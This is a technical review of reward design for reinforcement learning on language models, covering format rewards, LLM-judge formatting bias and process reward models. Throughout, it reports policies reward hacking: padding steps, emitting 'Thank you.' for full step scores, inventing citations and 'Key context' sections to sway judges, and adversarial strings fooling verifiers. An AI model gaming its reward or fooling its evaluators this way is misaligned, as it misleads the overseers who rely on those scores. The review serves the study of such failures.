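A format check can affect training by changing only the format of a model's output. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a policy filled in a checklist for each X-ray, and any record that broke the schema counted as wrong. Over 70 training steps, invalid records fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, and the average number of findings listed rose from 10.4 to all 12. However, the policy marked about as many findings present as before, and the researchers detected no change in its verdicts.

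### Training on format alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested a reward based only on format. A response earned 1 if it contained a box with valid mathematical content and 0 otherwise. The check rejected malformed expressions such as "x +* 2" but accepted $x^2 + 12y = 1$ and any number, whether or not it was the correct answer.

For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast under the format-only reward as under a reward for correct answers. Those steps produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then stalled and had barely improved further after 100 steps. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, and its last column shows the format-only run's gain as a share of the correctness run's gain.

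| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with extra maths training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

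Xin and colleagues argue that the reward brings out ability the model already has. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model solved 94.0% of one benchmark, the same as after format training.

A small open experiment in 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school problems and rewarded only the presence of answer tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, compliance had already reached 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. This was a single run on a very small model, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the changes.

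A little algebra shows how the same kind of reward can do both. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that pass the format check on some question. To a first approximation, GRPO with a format-only reward pushes correctness in proportion to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big[P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail})\big]$$

The bracket determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If well-formatted rollouts are right more often than the rest, accuracy rises along with format, even though the reward ignores accuracy. If they are right less often, accuracy falls. The square root scales this change and is close to its maximum of 0.5 when $p = 0.438$, falls to 0.18 when $p = 0.968$, and is zero when every rollout passes. This fits both the stall in one study and the lack of any recovery in the other.

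Each study also has a run that suggests whether format compliance and correctness improve together or compete. When Xin and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, format compliance on one benchmark rose from 87.3% to 95.0%, so the two seem to improve together on that model. One reason may be that the untrained model often repeated itself and gave multiple boxed answers, which stopped within 15 steps. In the small experiment, rewarding any response that contained the right number raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but lowered compliance from 0.390 to 0.062, so writing the tags and solving the problem apparently competed on that model. Rewarding both, with weights of 0.3 on format and 0.7 on the answer, raised both compliance and accuracy.

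A third result lies between these two. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find points in images, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for exactly one non-empty answer span. In one condition, they replaced every training image with a grey canvas. The starting model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly without images, so the policy could earn little beyond the format half. After 30 steps, this policy was essentially no better at finding points when tested on real images, while a policy trained on real images had improved from 0.425 to 0.740.

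The Qwen maths models may also be a special case. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had memorized the test. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards trigger recall of memorized answers. But memorization can't fully explain the gains from format rewards. On three benchmarks believed to be free of contamination, Xin and colleagues' format-only run still raised the 7B model's average from 5.2 to 14.6, compared with 16.3 for the correctness reward.

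### Better answers or better placement

Some apparent gains come from how a program reads the answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which a model first ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and, after reinforcement learning, put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxes counts the first one as wrong. On 500 questions from that benchmark, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while one that also read answers stated in the text measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

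Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of 7B models. Each pair was a model before and after training on maths with a correctness reward, tested on three multiple-choice benchmarks from outside maths. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, and 82% of the pooled gain came from answer placement. The share was still 77% when independent language models read the responses. On a 32B pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from placement, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked to.

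This probably explains little of the maths results above, since Lyu found boxed answers in 96% to 97% of readable outputs on two standard maths benchmarks, both before and after training. It matters more when a policy meets a new kind of question or when a length limit cuts off the answer. In one evaluation Verma describes, the model used all 512 tokens on reasoning, and a fallback rule then picked a number from the unfinished working. With a higher token limit and a strict box reader, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference within sampling noise.

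### Legal style without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a policy on nothing but surface features. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, with an instruction to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w$$

where $\tilde c$, $\tilde l$ and $\tilde w$ measure the number of citations, legal terms and words. Each is the number of standard deviations above the untrained model's average, with a cap at 3 in either direction. Correctness and the answer line earned nothing.

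| Measure, on 320 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 kinds of question, and the missing answers account for the whole drop, since $0.109 \times 0.657 \approx 0.072$. In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained policy wrote 203 confident words about the severability of contract clauses without giving an answer.

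Sahoo and Shenk argue that never answering is optimal under such a reward. Their proof assumes that a policy can write equally long, citation-heavy text with or without an answer line. A policy that never answers then scores at least as high as any policy whose text has the same surface features. It scores strictly higher than a policy that sometimes gives a short, direct answer, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

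The proof is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It shows that the reward penalizes brevity and is unaffected by an answer at the end of a long essay. If anything, the two extra words would slightly increase the reward.

The length term in the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to hold that many words. Average length grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. Since the instructions put the answer last, a response that filled the limit was cut off before the answer.

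These results don't distinguish between two explanations. The policy may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have reached the length limit before answering. Both are reward hacking, but they would need different fixes. Rerunning the trained policy with a higher limit would help to tell them apart, which the paper leaves to future work. It's also unclear whether the policy could still reason about law. The 65.7% accuracy among answered questions rests on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five.

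The researchers also audited the citations. Their structural check accepted a case name if each party's name had at least three characters, and a full reference if it named a known law reporter with a plausible volume, page and year. On 84 test questions, the trained policy produced 12 case names, and all 12 passed, so requiring plausible-looking citations would have filtered out none of them. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, which suggests a memorized pattern. "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The rate of invented cases is unclear because the program that extracted the names kept only one word per party. For example, "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a correct reference to *International Shoe*. The researchers propose rewarding only citations found in a case-law database, but this wouldn't check whether a real case supports the claim.

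Their own warning score, meant to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, also failed. Length dominated the score, so it rose to nearly its maximum for almost every response and stopped distinguishing between them. A monitor built from the features that training rewards will tend to saturate along with the reward.

The paper proposes repairs that it does not test, including putting the answer first, capping the length reward below the token limit, and adding a reward for correctness. By the paper's figures, the correctness reward would need a weight above about 2 for a short correct answer to compete with a long essay.

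### When length becomes an exploit

Adding a correctness reward doesn't by itself prevent this. Xin and colleagues tried a reward that added the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to its correctness. By step 54, the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses, and accuracy had suffered badly. A length reward that peaks at half the maximum and then declines worked better. Combined with the format reward, and without an answer key, it brought the 7B model's average to 56.8, above the 53.0 from the correctness reward. Some responses to hard problems still repeated whole passages, which may be a way of collecting length reward.

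The shape of the reward seems to matter more than whether it measures length. The best single reward that Ahmadi and colleagues found gives 3 points for three or more lines of reasoning, regardless of their content. Added to the three fixed rewards, it raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 43.8% to 64.9%. The trained policy does not appear to have padded its responses. It averaged 6.13 lines, with more in correct responses (6.47) than in wrong ones (5.51). The reward stops growing at three lines, so further padding would have added nothing, while a correct answer still added points.

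*PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a strict format rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the policy from ending its output with gibberish. This limit could make training collapse early, and simpler format rewards often worked better.

### Layout and LLM judges

Replacing a rule with an LLM judge doesn't remove the incentive to polish surface features. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of whole answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and other markdown. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

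| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, which explains only part of the judges' preference for it. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

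A policy learned to exploit GPT-4o's response to layout, even though GPT-4o looks safe in this table. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, covering four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each whole answer with a reference. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted rose sharply, including on SimpleQA, which the policy had never trained on. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Repeating the judgment five times gave almost the same score, so this was a stable bias rather than noise.

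The policy had developed a recurring answer format. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section. The invented context could persuade a judge by itself, so its effect may not be limited to layout.

### The reformatting test

Su had another model add headings and bullets to stored answers without changing their content, then had the same judge score them again. If the judge scored only content, the scores should not change.

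| Answers from | Questions | Accepted as written | After GPT-4o rewrite | After GPT-5 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Exploiting policy | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

In the starting model's rows, a change of presentation alone appears to add 7 to 15 points, which is a measure of the judge's weakness. The exploiting policy's rows indicate how much of that weakness training has already exploited. Three of the policy's four scores fell slightly after rewriting, as expected if its answers already had the style the judge favours. The fourth, on SimpleQA with GPT-4o as the rewriter, rose 10 points, nearly as much as the starting model's 12. The test therefore gives much clearer evidence about the judge than about any one policy,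 and it needs more than one rewriter. The samples are also small, and the 4-point fall on HotpotQA amounts to six answers.

The test depends on the rewriter leaving the content unchanged. A strong model may correct a wrong answer or add a relevant fact, which would legitimately raise the score. One safeguard is to start from answers known to be wrong, so that every acceptance is an error. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a prompt for maths solutions that tells the rewriter to polish the presentation, keep the same steps and final answer, and fix no errors. Counting how many answers match the reference before and after rewriting would catch most accidental corrections. For a policy already under suspicion, reducing its answers to plain prose would be a more direct test than adding formatting, because a score that depends on layout should then fall sharply.

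Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the exploit since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt prevents it, because 15 of the 16 original runs showed no sign of the exploit either.

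## Scores for each reasoning step

Developers score reasoning steps with two aims that conflict. They want to reward sound derivations over lucky guesses, and to give the policy something to learn from when every final answer is wrong.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct final answers only. Annotators then read solutions that had reached the right answer and found six recurring faults. Some were harmless, such as computing x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asked for |x|. Others replaced the derivation, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

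In a "miracle step", the policy gets stuck and then writes the correct result without deriving it. In one example, the policy had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs, found a contradiction each time, then wrote down the right pair and checked it only for n = 1.

Many of these results probably come from memory. The team made the model answer without reasoning and collected its top 64 answers for each problem. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. The team acknowledges that this is only a correlation. An outcome reward would reinforce a remembered answer as strongly as a derived one.

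Much stronger models also take shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that 8.2% to 44.1% of frontier models' credited answers came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. This share rose from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Their detector caught only 61% of the cases experts flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

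However, some of these cases are debatable. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The answer is certainly right, because a number has only one prime factorization. The method counts as a shortcut only because the problem was supposed to test number theory.

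As a remedy, Mang and colleagues rewarded the whole derivation rather than each step. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a rubric for every training problem, aimed at the faults the annotators had found, and trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce Gemini's scores. Given the problem, the rubric and the full solution, this model produced a score from 0 to 10. That score replaced the outcome reward in an otherwise identical run of 200 training steps.

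| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a verified solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Preconditions not checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students. The rise in harmless errors may come from the longer derivations, which have more room for small slips.

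Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and verified the results, so the policy may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The team checked Gemini against human experts and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. The figures for 1,024 attempts are less reliable because the judge has many chances to make a mistake. If 100 attempts reach the right answer by unsound reasoning and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each one, it will pass at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Such errors could raise both models' figures, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure.

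The trained scorer also made mistakes, as 17.6% of the solutions it gave a 10 were unsound. It still spotted unsound solutions much better than an existing PRM, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38.

### What a process reward model predicts

Some process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Developers can produce the training labels automatically by having a model continue the partial solution several times and counting how often it succeeds. These labels depend partly on the model that writes the continuations, so a wrong step can get a good label if that model usually recovers from it. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

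Other PRMs judge whether each step is correct, or find the first wrong one. Human labels for this are expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 of them but covers only 12,000 problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the annotators with a language model that checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes matched the authors' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The labelling model did worse when it was shown the answer key, as it tended to accept flawed steps in solutions with right answers and reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

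A designer then has to turn the step scores into a reward. Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. The third step scores low because it contains a mistake, which the fourth corrects.

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Last score | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.08 |

The last score suits a PRM that predicts eventual success, because its final estimate accounts for the earlier steps. The minimum suits a PRM that detects errors, since one wrong step can invalidate a derivation. *VeriGate* (2026) computes its process reward as a product, which falls with every imperfect step.

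Researchers often use such rules to pick the best of several finished solutions. The policy can't adapt to the rule in that setting, but it can during training.

### Two policies trained only on step scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested what happens when a PRM supplies the entire reward (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems and tracked accuracy without rewarding it.

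One run used the last score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which predicts success, as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate, fluent solutions that were wrong. *VeriGate* describes a similar case, in which a neatly structured solution with a basic reasoning error earned a high process reward.

The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step, and took the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

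The two PRMs failed for different reasons. One was supposed to estimate the chance of success, so it was badly wrong if it gave 0.8 to solutions that almost never succeeded. The Qwen PRM arguably scored the opening sentence correctly, because its criterion is whether a step contains an error, not whether it makes progress. By that criterion, the search agent from the *Metropolis* example could write "First I need the director's name", stop there, and still score well.

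Tiwari and colleagues had also audited the PRMs without training a policy, and these audits gave little warning of the Qwen failure. In one audit, they edited existing problems or solutions. An ideal PRM's score would stay the same after a rephrasing and drop sharply for a corrupted solution. The table gives the average change in reward.

| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
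| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM looks like the better verifier here, but the last row is doubtful. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably catches swapped problems and Qwen mostly misses them, which is the opposite of what the row shows.

In the other audit, the team searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of eight wrong solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from another year. It was mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen PRM's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

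The PRM that best resisted this attack still collapsed completely in training. The attack could only add text to a solution that already contained an error, and under minimum scoring one bad step is enough to keep the reward low. In training, the policy could instead leave the solution out.

### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the reward gain under the Skywork PRM came from wording. They had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

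| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$, and rewording removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$ of that, so about 43% of the gain ($0.169 / 0.395$) depended on style.

The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning. It could come from longer working or more impressive-looking mathematics. The team also did not reword the starting policy's solutions, so the test has no control. In the earlier audit, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02, which suggests that most of the 0.169 drop is specific to the trained policy, although that audit used the larger Skywork PRM.

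The experiment was small, with one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and one year's competition problems, and the paper shows one training curve for each PRM. Conditions were close to a worst case, because honest attempts at such hard problems almost always failed. The results show that ordinary training can find these exploits, but not how often it would do so with a stronger policy on problems that policy can partly solve.

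### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Summing the step scores rewards extra steps even when the PRM scores every step accurately. In the table below, sound steps score 0.8, a wrong step scores −0.7, and a harmless opening sentence scores 0.9.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| The same work split into 10 steps | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
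| 9 sound steps and 1 wrong | 6.5 | 0.65 | −0.7 |
| 29 sound steps and 1 wrong | 22.5 | 0.75 | −0.7 |
| A harmless opening sentence | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When step scores are added up, splitting each step in two can double the reward, and a long wrong solution can outscore a short correct one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the more general point that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts. The process version of GRPO weakens this incentive by subtracting the group's average step score from each step's score, so a step adds to the total only if it scores above average, as easy, safe steps usually do.

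Averaging reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it. Rahman and colleagues tried the reward

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in four is wrong, $k/n = 0.75$. Splitting each of the three sound steps into ten gives $30/31 \approx 0.97$, although the error is still there. Another of their formulas divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put entire solutions into a single step, which earned the full 1/1.

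The same problem affects rewards for critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticize answers and gave it a process reward for matching human criticisms. When the reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the model matched, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A reward that also measured precision worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

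Rahman and colleagues got strong results from a simpler design that ignores the number of steps. Their PRM checks each step in writing, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, and that verdict is the only reward. The trained policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 43.9% for a policy rewarded using the answer key and 34.5% for the starting model. The written checks seem to matter, because a version that labelled the steps without explanations reached only 44.1%.

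The policy also learned to exploit this verdict when the answer format was unrestricted. It appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM gave full marks for that problem, and test accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame summation for most hacking of PRMs and propose a method called PURE, which credits steps according to the worst one. Let $r_t$ be the PRM's score for step $t$ of $n$, and let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. The credit for step $t$ is

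$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get no credit or blame. In practice the method uses a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls and then adds the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

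As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step and the sums equal $G_t$.

The paper illustrates the difference with a rollout from training. The rollout's first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. The last two columns show the credit for each step before any baseline is subtracted, with $T = 1$.

| Step | PRM score | Credit, sum | Credit, soft minimum |
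|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes solving less likely and planning much more likely, even though this rollout failed. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem. Under the soft minimum, training makes every step less likely and penalizes the first wrong step most.

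Training runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used summed credit collapsed at step 25. By step 80, their average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With minimum credit and no answer key, the model averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with a reward based on the answer key. It also needed only about 30% as many steps as with the answer-key reward to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

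These scores come from the best saved checkpoint, so they don't reflect the reward hacking that followed. At about step 270, the policy trained on PRM scores alone began to hack even the minimum. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, while its reward rose and its accuracy fell. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the PRM.

This is essentially the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues observed under the Qwen PRM, which also used minimum scoring. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimum scoring removes the incentive to pad and creates an incentive to stop early. If each real step independently has a 10% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution avoids bad scores 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), while a single step avoids one 90% of the time. The PRM also reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you."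 can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

Collapse may come sooner when a policy's honest attempts to solve problems rarely earn reward. It took about 270 steps with a 7-billion-parameter policy on problems it could often solve, and fewer than 100 with the much weaker policy on AIME problems. But the two studies also used different PRMs and training settings, so this explanation is only a guess.

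When a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the right answer, training stayed stable and the best average score rose to 53.3. The accuracy gain is less certain than the stability gain because almost all of it came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two other starting models gained 2 to 3 points on average from the same addition.

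Checking final answers against an answer key did not prevent every collapse. In one run with doubled process rewards, a few long, highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer, so they passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared.

### Step rewards that cancel

A more principled approach is to design step rewards so that no rollout can gain by collecting them. This method, called potential-based shaping, comes from a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

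A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every partial solution, for example its estimated chance of success. The reward for a step is the change in potential that it causes:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt alone and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ steps. (The general formula multiplies the first term by a discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1.) Over a rollout of $n$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

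$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero for every finished rollout, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Suppose the potential of a prompt is 0.3:

- **Normal solution:** the potential goes 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0. The rewards are +0.2, +0.4 and −0.9, which add up to −0.3.
- **Padded solution:** the potential goes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0. The rewards are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.05 and −0.95, which add up to −0.3.
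- **Opening sentence only:** the potential goes 0.3, 0. The only reward is −0.3.

The step rewards add up to the same total for every rollout of a given prompt, so they can't change which policy has the highest expected reward. This holds for any potential, however inaccurate.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) adapts two related methods to PRMs. The simpler one, GRM, subtracts the rollout's average step score from each step's score. For example, scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero. The other, ADOPS, adjusts the step rewards only as much as needed to stop wrong solutions from outscoring right ones.

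They tested both on a fixed dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with every step labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they found the solutions with the highest total reward, summed over the steps and the final answer.

| Step rewards | Right, top score | Right, lower score | Wrong, top score | Wrong, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, summed | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
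| Delta, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6), and most correct solutions did not get the top score. The summed labels would therefore give a policy an incentive to produce wrong solutions with many steps that look good.

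GRM's design guaranteed its perfect results. Its step rewards always add up to zero, so the total reward equals the reward for the final answer, and no wrong solution could have received the highest total. The table therefore only confirms the algebra, and the researchers did not train a policy with either method.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof is about the best possible policy, which training never reaches. The model being trained can still behave badly during a run of a few hundred updates, especially with GRPO's clipping and normalization.

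The guarantee also has a cost that appears when the rewards are added up from one step to the end of the rollout. If the final answer earns $R$ and the potential is zero at the end, the total from step $t$ onwards is

$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{n} F_k = R - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The last term depends only on what came before step $t$, so it is the same whatever the policy writes next. In a basic policy-gradient method, subtracting it can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. When every answer in a group is wrong, $R = 0$ and the average update from the step rewards is zero. In GRPO with a single advantage per rollout, the step rewards have no effect at all, because subtracting the group's average removes them.

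Learning from groups with no right answers was one of the main reasons to score steps. A designer can restore the signal by crediting each step only with its own change in potential, ignoring what follows, but the guarantee no longer applies. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potentials in this looser way, to describe what a good step reward should look like (positive while the proof is sound, negative at the first error, zero afterwards), and claims no formal guarantee.

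A similar conflict arises with unsound derivations. Shaping preserves what is optimal under the outcome reward, which gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through a miracle step. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward reduced miracle steps because it changed which solutions score best. But any reward that changes which solutions score best also lets the policy gain by fooling the scorer.

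Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, start from shaping but don't let the rewards cancel. Their Conditional Reward Modeling trains a PRM to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that every earlier step was sound. The chance that the reasoning is still sound after $t$ steps is $S(t) = \prod_{k \le t}(1 - h(k))$. With $\log S(t)$ as the potential, each step earns

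$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log(1 - h(t))$$

These rewards add up to $\log S(n)$, the PRM's own estimate of success for the whole solution. The rollouts that the PRM rates highest therefore still get the most reward, and the guarantee does not cover a policy trained on these rewards alone. But $r_t$ is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total.

Without an answer key, this method averaged 48.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for a reward based on the answer key, 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary PRM. With the ordinary PRM, the policy's output became long and repetitive while accuracy fell, which did not happen with the new rewards. In principle, a single harmless sentence could still earn close to the maximum reward, which is zero, so the policy may still have an incentive to stop early.

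### Reasoning that determines the answer

All these methods assume that the written steps produced the answer. If the policy reached its answer another way, a step score rewards an inaccurate account of how it did so. One possible response is to reward reasoning for being informative, measured for instance by how well it helps another model predict the policy's behaviour. Scoring the text of the reasoning also carries a risk, because penalizing what a judge sees there can make the reasoning less informative.

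Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed the parameter update but not the reward. They wanted information from the prompt to reach the answer through the written reasoning rather than directly. One of their four methods, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. Two others block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during the update, one entirely and the other only for the learning signal. The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the answer has to rely less on it.

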